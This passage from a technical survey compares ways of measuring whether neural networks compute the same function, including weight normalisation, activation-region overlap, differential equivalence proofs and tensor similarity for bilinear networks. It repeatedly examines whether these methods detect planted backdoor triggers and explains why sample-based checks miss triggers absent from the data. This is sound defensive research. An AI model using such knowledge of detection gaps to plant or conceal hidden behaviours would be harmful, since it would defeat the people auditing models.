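|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks, raw weights | 62.9% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Fully connected networks, chains up to that layer | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| Convolutional networks, raw weights | 9.7% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Convolutional networks, chains up to that layer | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The chains even helped with tasks the classifier wasn't trained on. For fully connected networks trained on these new tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the most similar network had been trained on the same task at least 98% of the time.

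Wang and colleagues conclude that repeated training runs converge to similar solutions, but their experiment tests only whether networks trained on the same task have something recognisable in common. A digit classifier with a backdoor and one without could both be recognisable as digit classifiers. The method also requires thousands of trained networks before it can be used to compare any pair.

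More basically, the formula leaves out the activation function. Consider two networks, each with one input and two hidden neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. In the first, both output weights are 1, so the network computes the absolute value of $x$. In the second, both are 0, so the output is always 0. Both networks have $C_1 = 2$. Both also have $C_2 = 0$, because $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$ in the first and the output weights are 0 in the second. Chain normalisation therefore cannot distinguish the absolute value from a constant. It can't distinguish $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ either, because multiplying by the transpose removes the sign.

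### Comparing where neurons switch on

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, keeps the ReLU in the comparison by describing each hidden neuron by the inputs that switch it on. The ideal version of the measure has three steps:

1. Scale each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. This removes the scaling symmetry.
2. Choose a bounded region $K$ of inputs to the layer, and find the part of $K$ in which the neuron is active. This part is the neuron's activation region.
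3. Compare two neurons by how much their regions $R$ and $S$ overlap, using the Jaccard distance:

$$d(R,S) = 1 - \frac{\text{volume of } R \cap S}{\text{volume of } R \cup S}$$

If $K$ runs from 0 to 10, and one neuron is active above 2 and another above 4, then their active regions share a length of 6 and together cover a length of 8, so the distance is $1 - 6/8 = 0.25$. To compare two layers, Kutomanov pairs up their neurons so that the total distance is as small as possible, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter.

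This ideal version needs no data, although choosing $K$ amounts to choosing a reference distribution that weights every point in $K$ equally and ignores everything outside it. It is impractical because calculating such volumes exactly in many dimensions is #P-hard, and so at least as hard as any NP problem. Kutomanov instead replaces volumes with counts. The method runs the network on a sample, records whether each neuron is on or off for each input, and calculates the overlap from these records. The sample can come from an existing dataset or from points spread across the input space.

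The computed version is therefore an activation measure and, like others, can miss mechanisms that the sample doesn't activate. Kutomanov sets aside any neuron that is off for the whole sample, because its record of zeros contains nothing to compare. This would exclude a ReLU neuron that detects a trigger absent from the sample. For a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons, Kutomanov calculates that about 2.05 million inputs are enough to estimate how often each neuron is active to within five percentage points, with 99% confidence. A neuron that responds to one input in ten million would have an 81% chance of staying off throughout such a sample.

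### Proving that two networks agree within a tolerance

Formal equivalence checking replaces the score with a proof. Someone specifies a region $X$ of inputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and a program tries to prove that

$$|f(x) - f'(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

*NeuroDiff* (2020) is a program of this kind, in which $X$ is a box that sets a lower and an upper limit on each input number. Developers usually run such a check after compressing a network, for example by rounding its weights or removing some of its neurons, to find out whether it still behaves like the original.

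A proof of equivalence covers only the input region specified for it. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $f'(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$. On $[-1, 1]$ the extra neuron's input lies between $-3$ and $-1$, so the neuron is always off and the functions are identical. On $[-1, 3]$ its input reaches 1, and the functions differ by up to 1. A proof that they agree on $[-1, 1]$ is therefore correct even though they differ by 998 at $x = 1000$.

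The obvious proof method, calculating the range of each network's output separately and subtracting, gives very loose limits on the difference because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose a neuron in the original network computes $1.00x$, its compressed counterpart computes $0.99x$, and $x$ lies between 0 and 10. The separate ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.9, so subtracting them shows only that the difference lies between $-9.9$ and 10. The actual difference is $0.01x$, which never exceeds 0.1.

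Differential verification instead follows the difference itself through the layers. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the activations of the two networks after some layer, and $\delta = a - a'$. At the input, $\delta$ is zero. The next layer's weights turn it into

$$(Wa + b) - (W'a' + b') = W\delta + (W - W')a' + (b - b')$$

The term $W\delta$ passes on the earlier difference, and the rest is the difference that this layer adds. In the example this gives $0.01x$, which leads to the correct limit of 0.1.

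At the ReLU, $\delta$ stays the same if both neurons are on throughout the region and becomes zero if both are off. If one is on and the other off, the difference is the active neuron's value, with a plus or minus sign. Unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others, are harder to handle, so the program uses a simpler range that is certain to contain the true difference. This step doesn't have to widen the range, because the difference after two ReLUs always lies between zero and the difference before them.

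*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ranges tight by writing each quantity as a constant plus multiples of unknown numbers between $-1$ and 1. When two quantities share an unknown, subtracting one from the other can cancel it. If the final range is still too wide for the tolerance, the paper's tool, VeryDiff, cuts the input region in half and checks each half separately. Fewer neurons are unstable over a smaller region, so the ranges become narrower.

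Following the difference works well only if corresponding neurons are in the same position. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and a copy with its two hidden neurons swapped, with both inputs between $-1$ and 1. Computing each network's output range separately bounds the difference between $-2$ and 2, but following the difference with simple ranges bounds it only between $-4$ and 4, because $W - W'$ is large. The true difference is zero, which the program would find immediately if the neurons were matched first. Permutation matching can therefore help even if its cosine isn't a reliable score.

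For the 40-bit trigger, the method succeeds in one pass through the weights. The two networks differ by $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s(x) - 39)$. If each input lies between 0 and 1, then $s(x)$ lies between 0 and 40, so the exact range of the difference is 0 to $c$.

### Why proofs are hard for large networks

That trigger is easy because it involves only one ReLU. In general, a network with $n$ unstable neurons can have up to $2^n$ on/off combinations. Within any one combination both networks are linear, so finding their largest difference is routine. But 50 unstable neurons allow up to about $10^{15}$ combinations.

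Cleverer methods can skip many of these but probably can't avoid the problem entirely. Earlier researchers had shown that, for ReLU networks, finding an input on which two networks' outputs differ by more than the tolerance is NP-complete. Teuber and colleagues prove the same for finding an input on which the networks' labels differ. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. This is because a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables, so that its output rises above zero only near a solution. Proving that this network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero then means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

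This also explains why the three demands are hard to meet together. If a score for ReLU networks were quick to calculate and reached its maximum only for functionally equivalent networks, we could use it to solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. A score can avoid this obstacle by working only for a more restricted kind of network or by giving up the guarantee that a maximum score means equivalence.

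Current tools have become much faster, but they have been tested on small networks. Teuber and colleagues report that VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) tests its method on classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on ACAS Xu, a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Both methods are designed for feedforward ReLU networks, whereas language models also use attention and often smooth activation functions.

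A proof attempt can fail because the networks differ or because the ranges are too loose. VeryDiff can't always determine which by splitting the region into smaller parts, so its failure to find a proof isn't evidence of a hidden mechanism.

### Equal labels and confident predictions

For a classifier, the user may care only about the label. Close outputs don't guarantee equal labels. If one network gives two classes scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02 but the labels differ. Teuber and colleagues found that following the difference between the networks didn't help to prove that labels are equal, because even a tiny difference can change the label where the original network is almost undecided between two classes. They add that label equality is usually impossible to prove over a large region, since pruning a network always changes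 its behaviour somewhere.

They propose requiring equal labels only where the original network is confident. If it gives class $i$ a probability of at least $\delta$ (here a threshold, unrelated to the difference above), then before the final conversion to probabilities its score for $i$ exceeds its score for any other class $j$ by at least

$$z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

This margin is 2.197 for a 90% threshold. If compression changes no score by more than 1.09, the margin shrinks by at most 2.18 and the label stays the same. VeryDiff could certify 327% more cases of this kind than α,β-CROWN.

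This guarantee would cover many backdoors. An untampered digit classifier is usually still confident about a clear 7 with a bright pixel in the corner, so a proof for a region that includes such pictures would rule out a tampered copy that labels them differently. The guarantee would not cover triggers that work only on pictures that the untampered network classifies with low confidence.

An attempt to prove equivalence over a region of inputs can expose a backdoor only if the region includes the trigger. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier proofs covered only small parts of the input space, such as tiny regions around chosen data points. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the region allows each pixel to change by at most 0.05, it excludes any picture whose corner pixel has turned from black to white. Proving equivalence around all 10,000 MNIST test pictures would therefore miss the same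 backdoor that running the networks on those pictures misses.

### The worst case and the average

A proof bounds the largest difference in the region, while most scores measure an average. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ on $[-1, 3]$, the largest difference is 1, but the average is 0.125 if every point counts equally. An average close to zero doesn't rule out a strong backdoor, as with the one triggered input among a thousand. A proof with a tolerance of 1 rules out any backdoor that changes the output by more than 1, as long as the region contains the trigger.

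Li and colleagues argue that a worst-case test is often too strict. A developer might have to reject an efficient compressed network because of a single improbable input, and a failed test doesn't show whether the networks differ on 0.5% of inputs or on 10%. Their method, SimCert, instead requires the difference to stay within $\varepsilon$ on at least a share $\gamma$ of the region, measured by volume. In the example on $[-1, 3]$, the difference is at most 0.5 for every $x$ up to 2.5, which is 87.5% of the region, so the pair would satisfy the condition with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.85$ even though it fails the strict version.

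SimCert finds a share that it can guarantee by combining limits on the difference with a statistical inequality that accounts for how little the difference usually varies. The guarantee is valid but can be far below the true share. In one illustration by Li and colleagues, $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $-1$ and 1, and the difference lies between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$. Their inequality guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 with a probability of at least 0.236, compared with 0.139 for an older inequality. Solving for $x$ directly shows that the difference stays within 0.5 whenever $x$ is above about $-0.56$, which has a probability of 0.78.

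Measuring by volume can also miss rare triggers. The earlier trigger of four nearly white pixels takes up one part in 3.3 million of the space of all pictures, so a network with this backdoor could still satisfy the condition with $\gamma = 0.999999$. Recognisable digits take up an even smaller share, so a compressed classifier could disagree with the original on every real digit and still pass. Li and colleagues also calculate a certified radius, which is how far every input number can vary around a chosen input before the guaranteed share drops below $\gamma$. This keeps the check close to realistic pictures, but someone again has to choose which ones.

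## Tensor similarity, a score computed from the weights of polynomial networks

ReLU networks are hard to compare because a ReLU can output zero over a wide range of inputs and then switch on. A polynomial such as $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ can't do this, because two polynomials that agree throughout a region of inputs, however small, agree everywhere. A finite list of coefficients fixes a polynomial's value on every input, so comparing coefficients should be enough to compare networks built entirely from polynomials. In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed tensor similarity, which is the cosine between two networks' lists of coefficients. Most of the method is devoted to defining the lists so that equal functions get equal lists, and to calculating the cosine without writing the lists out.

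### Layers that multiply

The building block is the bilinear layer, which uses multiplication where an ordinary layer uses ReLU. It applies two tables of weights, $L$ and $R$, to the same input, multiplies the results element by element, and mixes the products with a third table, $D$:

$$f(x) = D\,[(Lx)\odot(Rx)]$$

If neuron $h$ has the weights $l_h$ in $L$ and $r_h$ in $R$, then output $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_h D_{kh}\,(l_h\cdot x)(r_h\cdot x) = x^\top A_k\,x, \qquad A_k = \sum_h D_{kh}\, l_h r_h^\top$$

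Each output is a quadratic polynomial, and entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $A_k$ is the weight of the product $x_i x_j$ in output $k$. Stacking the matrices for all outputs gives a third-order tensor, a table with three indices. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) worked out this form to make such layers easier to analyse. The form also covers linear and constant terms if the input has an extra entry that always equals 1.

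The tensor already removes several of the weight symmetries that distort a raw weight cosine. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of a sum. Multiplying $l_h$ by 10 and dividing $r_h$ by 10 leaves their product unchanged. Two identical neurons, each with half the outgoing weight, add up to the same matrix as one neuron with the full weight.

One ambiguity remains. A network can compute $x_1x_2$ by taking $x_1$ from $L$ and $x_2$ from $R$, or the other way round:

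$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices have no nonzero entry in common, so their cosine is 0 even though the functions are identical. Symmetrisation fixes this by replacing each matrix with the average of itself and its transpose. Both matrices then have $\tfrac12$ in the two off-diagonal corners, and the cosine is 1. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show why symmetrisation does not change the function. It removes a matrix $M$ with $M^\top = -M$, so $x^\top M x = -x^\top M x$, and $x^\top M x$ must be zero for every input.

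With $A_k$ and $B_k$ now standing for the symmetrised matrices of two networks, tensor similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g) = \frac{\sum_k \langle A_k, B_k\rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_k\lVert A_k\rVert_F^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k\lVert B_k\rVert_F^2}}$$

where $\langle A_k,B_k\rangle$ means multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. Networks with different numbers of neurons pose no problem. One network might compute $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with two neurons, one for each square, and another might use a single neuron that computes $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$. Before symmetrisation the cosine between their matrices is 0.71, and afterwards it is 1.

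### What a score of 1 guarantees

Every quadratic polynomial has exactly one symmetric matrix, and the cosine between two lists is 1 only if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Two networks with one bilinear layer therefore score 1 exactly when $g(x) = c\,f(x)$ for every possible input, with the same positive number $c$ for all outputs. Two such classifiers with a score of 1 choose the same label for every possible picture, though one may be more confident than the other.

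A score below 1 can overstate the difference between classifiers. Adding the same term to all of a classifier's outputs doesn't change the probabilities computed from them, so two networks that differ only by such a term score less than 1 even though they give identical probabilities.

The guarantee also requires a score of exactly 1, which is hard to verify on a computer because of rounding. If the networks differ by an unrelated term whose coefficients have a fraction $\delta$ of the original's length, the cosine is about $1 - \delta^2/2$. With $\delta = 0.0003$, the difference from 1 is within the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit numbers. Also checking the length of the difference, $\lVert A_k - B_k\rVert_F$, helps because it shrinks only in proportion to $\delta$ and so stays detectable at smaller values of $\delta$.

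### Several layers at once

Feeding one bilinear layer into another multiplies quadratics together, so two layers give polynomials of degree 4 and $n$ layers give degree $2^n$. The coefficients soon become too numerous to write out. With 100 inputs and four layers, the tensor for a single output has 16 input indices and $10^{32}$ entries.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this by working upwards from the input and keeping one small table per layer. Entry $(p,q)$ of the table $G^{(i)}$ is the inner product between the tensor of the $p$-th output of layer $i$ in one network and that of the $q$-th output of layer $i$ in the other. The first network's weights in the layer are $L, R, D$, and the second's are $L', R', D'$.

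1. Start with the identity matrix, $G^{(0)} = I$, because both networks have the same inputs and each input matches only itself.
2. At each layer, calculate four products with the previous table $G$: $LGL'^\top$, $RGR'^\top$, $LGR'^\top$ and $RGL'^\top$.
3. Combine them element by element and apply the outgoing weights:

$$G^{(i)} = \tfrac12\, D\left[(LGL'^\top)\odot(RGR'^\top) + (LGR'^\top)\odot(RGL'^\top)\right]D'^\top$$

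4. After the last layer, add up the diagonal. This gives the numerator of the score.
5. Repeat the procedure for each network with itself to get the two lengths in the denominator.

The two terms in step 3 correspond to the two ways of pairing the factors, so the formula symmetrises each layer in turn. The computation takes a few matrix multiplications per layer.

Symmetrising each layer only partly symmetrises the whole polynomial. The four inputs of a degree-4 polynomial can be ordered in 24 ways, but the recursion averages only over swaps within a layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't attempt to average over all orders because this would break up the layered structure and require the full tensor.

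Two networks that both compute $x_1^2x_2^2$ show how this can go wrong. One calculates $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second. The other calculates $x_1x_2$ in its first layer and squares it in its second. The symmetric matrices for $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, while the matrix for $x_1x_2$ has them only off the diagonal. Every inner product after the first layer is therefore zero, and so is everything the recursion calculates from them. The networks get a score of 0 even though they compute the same function, whereas averaging over all 24 orders would have given 1.

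For deep networks, a score of 1 still proves that the functions are proportional, because proportional tensors compute proportional functions. But a lower score doesn't prove that they differ, since the networks may compute the same function while dividing the computation differently between layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe their metric as capturing global functional equivalence, which is too strong for networks with more than one layer. The metric also doesn't meet their own requirement that a score shouldn't depend on which layers a mechanism occupies.

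How often trained networks fall into this gap is unclear. A network is identifiable if its function determines its weights, apart from reordering and rescaling the neurons. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a deep polynomial network whose neurons raise a weighted sum to a fixed power is identifiable exactly when every pair of successive layers is. Two identifiable networks of this kind with the same shape and the same function would score 1, because the tensor ignores reordering and rescaling.

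The direction that still holds is useful for checking a compressed network. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) shrink a stack of bilinear layers by discarding the least important directions between layers, and they can limit the change to the whole tensor in advance. If the change is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tensor's length, the cosine between the original and compressed networks is at least $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, or 0.995 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In a three-layer classifier of house numbers, they could discard about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

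### An average over Gaussian inputs

To see how a Gaussian enters the score, take two networks with a single output each, $f(x) = x^\top A x$ and $g(x) = x^\top B x$, and draw every input independently from a standard Gaussian. The average product of their outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] = \sum_{i,j,k,l} A_{ij}B_{kl}\;\mathbb{E}[x_ix_jx_kx_l]$$

A theorem by Isserlis gives the average of four such variables. It is the number of ways to split them into two pairs so that both members of each pair are the same variable. For $x_1x_1x_2x_2$ there is one way, and for $x_1x_1x_1x_1$ there are three. Pairing $i$ with $j$ and $k$ with $l$ adds up the diagonals of $A$ and $B$ separately, which gives their traces. The other two pairings each match the entries of $A$ with those of $B$. So

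$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] = \operatorname{tr}A\,\operatorname{tr}B + 2\langle A,B\rangle$$

Dividing by the same expression for each network with itself, under a square root, gives a second version of the score, which uses what Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the Gaussian metric. It equals the cosine between the two networks' outputs on an unlimited number of Gaussian inputs. For pure polynomials of degree $n$, the formula becomes

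$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] = \sum_{m=0}^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}\binom{n}{2m}^2\big((2m-1)!!\big)^2(n-2m)!\;\langle\tau^mA,\tau^mB\rangle$$

where $\tau$ sets two input indices equal and sums over them, $m$ counts the pairs formed inside each network's own tensor, and $(2m-1)!!$ is the number of ways to pair up $2m$ things.

The plain score also has a reference distribution, at least for pure quadratics. The trace of $A$ is the average of $f$ over Gaussian inputs, so subtracting the product of the two networks' averages from the average of their product leaves $2\langle A,B\rangle$, the covariance of the outputs. For single-output networks, the plain score is therefore the correlation between their outputs on Gaussian inputs, and the Gaussian version is the cosine without subtracting the averages. Both treat the input coordinates as independent, centred on zero and equally variable, which describes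 photographs poorly and text even worse.

### A term that clean data cannot show

The polynomials $f(x) = x_1^2$ and $g(x) = x_1^2 + c\,x_2^2$ have identical outputs whenever $x_2 = 0$. In a picture, $x_2$ could be the brightness of a corner pixel that is black in every clean image. Every output measure then gives its perfect score on clean data. Polynomials that agree on a region agree everywhere, but the points with $x_2 = 0$ form a line in the plane of possible inputs, not a region, so $f$ and $g$ can still differ elsewhere.

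The matrices differ. $A$ has 1 and 0 on its diagonal, and $B$ has 1 and $c$, which gives

$$\text{plain score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}, \qquad \text{Gaussian score} = \frac{3+c}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{3+2c+3c^2}}$$

| $c$ | Output cosine on clean data | Plain score | Gaussian score | Outputs at $(1, 10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.816 | 1 and 101 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1 and 11 |
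| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.99996 | 1 and 2 |

For $c = 1$, both weight-based scores show a difference that no amount of clean data would reveal. For $c = 0.1$, both scores are so close to 1 that most people would call the networks the same, although one output is eleven times the other at $(1, 10)$. A high score doesn't limit how much the outputs can differ on a single input, because inputs like this one are rare under a standard Gaussian and contribute little to the average.

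If $x_2$ had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the Gaussian score for $c = 0.1$ would be 0.42. Changing the input's units has the same effect, so the choice of input scaling affects the score.

With a single bilinear layer, though, the worst case is easy to calculate from the same matrices. The difference between two outputs is itself a quadratic with matrix $A - B$, and it can't exceed

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le |\lambda|_{\max}\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

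where $|\lambda|_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A - B$. For $c = 0.1$ at $(1,10)$, the limit is $0.1\times101 = 10.1$ and the actual difference is 10. The corresponding eigenvector is the direction in which the two outputs differ most, so a tester can read off the most revealing input instead of searching for it.

Pearce and colleagues use eigenvectors in this way to find out what a single network does. One test case came from a public challenge in which an image classifier applied a secret rule, answering "true" if a picture resembled one particular handwritten 1 or the same image with black and white swapped. They trained a bilinear network on this task and decomposed the matrix for "true" minus "false". It had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the secret 1. People who had solved the challenge on the original architecture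 had needed the dataset and a hint. In a network trained on ordinary digits without protection against overfitting, the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the edge. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to build a pattern by hand that made the network misread digits, although it covered only pixels active in less than 1% of the pictures.

### The backdoor in the house-number classifier

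Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity on the house-number classifier trained on the black diamond. The network has a linear input stage, one bilinear layer with 256 neurons, and a linear output stage, all without constant terms. They first trained it normally, then continued training with the diamond added to 10% of the photographs.

As with the raw weights, they measured separation as the average similarity between checkpoints from the same side of the planting minus the average similarity between checkpoints from opposite sides.

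| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean photographs | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensors, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensors, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on photographs with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity, which uses no photographs, separated the two groups more than twice as well as comparing outputs on clean photographs did. Only the comparison that used the trigger itself did better. Restricting the tensor to the output for digit 9 nearly doubled the separation.

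This experiment doesn't show that tensor similarity can detect an unknown backdoor. Only someone who already knows which checkpoints predate the backdoor can calculate the separation. A customer with one suspicious network has no earlier checkpoints to compare it with, and an owner with the original and a fine-tuned copy gets only one score. Harmless fine-tuning would also lower that score, so a tester would need to know how much change to expect from ordinary training. Singling out digit 9 also required knowing the attacker's target. A tester could easily check all ten outputs, but the output for digit 4 changed too, presumably because a 4 looks like a 9.

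Comparing separations across measures also needs care, because a score that normally spreads over a wide range will tend to have larger separations even if it is no better at telling the groups apart. The difference between 0.24 and 0.15 suggests that correcting for symmetries helped, but one network and one trigger aren't enough to determine by how much.

### Forgetting, modular addition and a small language model

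The classifier that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained on the digits in stages, removing the 9 and later restoring it, comes closer to providing a control. In the tensor for digit 9, the checkpoints from after the removal were similar to those from before the network had seen a 9 and unrelated to those from the stages that included it. An extra stage of training on all ten digits, before the removal, left the network similar to its earlier state, so the score didn't react strongly to further training alone. CKA on the outputs and the raw weight cosine showed the same changes much more faintly.

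They then trained a second network, from a different random start and on different photographs, and measured how learning the 9 changed its tensor by subtracting the earlier tensor from the later one. The similarity between this change and the first network's checkpoints fell when the 9 disappeared and rose when it returned. Raw weights couldn't be used like this, because the neurons of separately trained networks don't correspond. In principle, someone could build a template like this from a known backdoor and look for it in other networks, but nobody seems to have tried this.

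The third test used addition modulo 113. Networks trained on this task often memorise the training examples first and learn the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear network with 64 hidden neurons on 60% of the 12,769 possible sums for 100,000 steps. The checkpoints fell into three groups by tensor similarity, corresponding to the untrained network, the memorising network and the final solution.

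Their largest model was an attention-only language model with two layers and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 4 billion tokens of text. Standard attention passes its scores for pairs of tokens through softmax, which isn't a polynomial because it uses exponentials and division. The researchers instead used bilinear attention, which calculates two scores for each pair from separate weights and multiplies them.

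Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions, while four other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's ability to predict common sequences of words kept changing for most of training, which suggests that the phases reflect real changes in the model.

One of those four measures compared the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs. If tensor similarity were an average over such inputs, that measure should have shown the same phases. But that interpretation relies on an identity that requires full symmetrisation, and this model has two layers. Some of the transitions may therefore reflect computations moving between layers while the function stayed nearly the same, as in the two versions of $x_1^2x_2^2$. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues haven't worked out what the transitions correspond to.

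### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Since no real dataset is Gaussian, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked how well tensor similarity predicts output similarity on other distributions. They trained small bilinear networks to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, using nine distributions and five random seeds for each. They saved 14 checkpoints per network and compared pairs of checkpoints by tensor similarity and by the cosine between their outputs.

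The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions. These included uniform numbers, numbers that were mostly zero, correlated numbers and permutations of 1 to 4. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the first three numbers were Gaussian and the last was always $-10$.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the exception to unused weights. The last number is almost never the second-largest, so the network learns never to choose that position, and many of its weights stop affecting the answer while still counting in the tensor. The last number also never varies, so the data can't be used to test how the network responds to other values, but the tensor score includes those cases, as it does for the corner pixel that is always black. A low correlation is expected when a dataset leaves out part of the input space, because the two measures then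 describe different sets of inputs, and those are the datasets for which a weight-based score is most needed.

The other eight results are weak support because six of them come from networks that couldn't solve the task. Those six used distributions symmetric about zero, and a quadratic without constant or linear terms gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. The networks reached about 50% accuracy on five of the symmetric distributions and about 39% on the sixth. Only the three asymmetric distributions, one of which is the exception, produced networks with accuracy above 90%.

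There is also a practical objection to using the Gaussian for language models. A Gaussian input is an arbitrary blend of tokens that no user could type, and nearly all real strings of tokens are nonsense, so most of the score would depend on how two models behave on input that neither will ever receive. This partly helps someone looking for hidden mechanisms, since a trigger may well be a nonsense string. The general form of the score also allows other weightings, such as a dataset's covariance, but the score then depends on a dataset again.

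### A weight-based score for ordinary networks

Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), the first outside group to test tensor similarity, also point out in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* that it doesn't cover ReLU or softmax attention. Approximating these with polynomials would make tensor similarity applicable, but would also change the networks being compared.

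Lin and colleagues' own method, PARIS, works on ordinary image classifiers. It is a neural network that takes the weights leading up to a layer in each of two classifiers and predicts how similar the layers' activations are. To train it, they measured CKA and four other similarity scores on 1,000 images for many pairs of layers. Once trained, PARIS can estimate those scores for new classifiers without running them.

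To include tensor similarity in the comparison, they trained 300 three-layer linear networks, the simplest kind of polynomial network, on various regression problems. These are the correlations with scores calculated from activations:

| Score to be predicted | Tensor similarity | PARIS (better version) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| CKA with another kernel | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.67 | 0.84 |
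| GULP (based on linear prediction) | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Disagreement between trained readouts | 0.52 | 0.67 |

PARIS was trained on these scores, whereas tensor similarity is a fixed formula that uses no data and measures something else. Its close agreement with linear CKA is therefore more surprising, although linear networks leave little room for disagreement.

PARIS also shows that a measure can use only weights and still miss out-of-distribution mechanisms. Lin and colleagues say its predictions remain tied to the images used to measure the training scores. If a backdoor never affected those scores, nothing in PARIS's training would have taught it to recognise one, even though the weights it receives contain the trigger detector. Tensor similarity differs because its formula covers inputs outside any dataset.

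Lin and colleagues also tested a score by Chen and colleagues for convolutional networks whose filters are built from shared components. The score correlated at 0.93 with linear CKA on these networks, but an adapted version correlated at only 0.27 on ordinary convolutional networks. Like tensor similarity, it works well only on the kind of network it was designed for.

### Whether polynomial networks are good enough to use

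The restriction to polynomials would matter less if developers could switch to polynomial networks without losing much performance. When *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* appeared in 2023, nobody had shown whether bilinear layers remained competitive at larger scale. Later evidence is encouraging but comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

Pearce and colleagues replaced the feedforward layers of language models, which sit between the attention layers, with bilinear ones. With equal training time, the bilinear versions reached the same loss (the error in predicting the next token) as versions with SwiGLU, a type of layer common in current models. With equal data, they were marginally worse. Dooms and colleagues reported that they were 6% less sample-efficient. More training can make up for this when data is plentiful, but perhaps not when it is scarce.

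On house numbers, Dooms and colleagues compared stacks of bilinear layers with ReLU networks of the same depth:

| Layers | Bilinear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A purely linear model reached only 23%, so most of the bilinear networks' performance comes from the multiplications. The bilinear networks consistently scored about two percentage points below the ReLU networks, and longer training sometimes helped only the ReLU networks.

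Applying tensor similarity to a language model requires replacing softmax attention as well as the feedforward layers. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) tested both replacements by training four models with about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU feedforward layers with bilinear or softmax attention. He counted how many batches each model needed to reach the same loss. The choice of feedforward layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches than the standard model with SwiGLU layers and softmax attention.

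Riggs himself gives a range from 15% worse to 10% better, for several reasons. Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. He also compared training steps rather than hours, since softmax attention ran much faster with its specialised software. In earlier experiments with smaller models, the polynomial versions did much worse, which he attributes to training settings that other people had tuned for softmax. His models also normalise some quantities inside the attention layers, which isn't a polynomial operation, so the method wouldn't cover the models completely.

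Converting an existing model may take less compute than training a polynomial one from scratch. *Weight-Based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) reports that TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, can be fine-tuned into a bilinear variant. Conversion would be less helpful for finding backdoors, because fine-tuning fits the new layers to a dataset. If the dataset doesn't contain the trigger, nothing ensures that the converted model treats the trigger as the original did. Tensor similarity could then compare two converted models exactly, but the result wouldn't show whether the originals had a backdoor.
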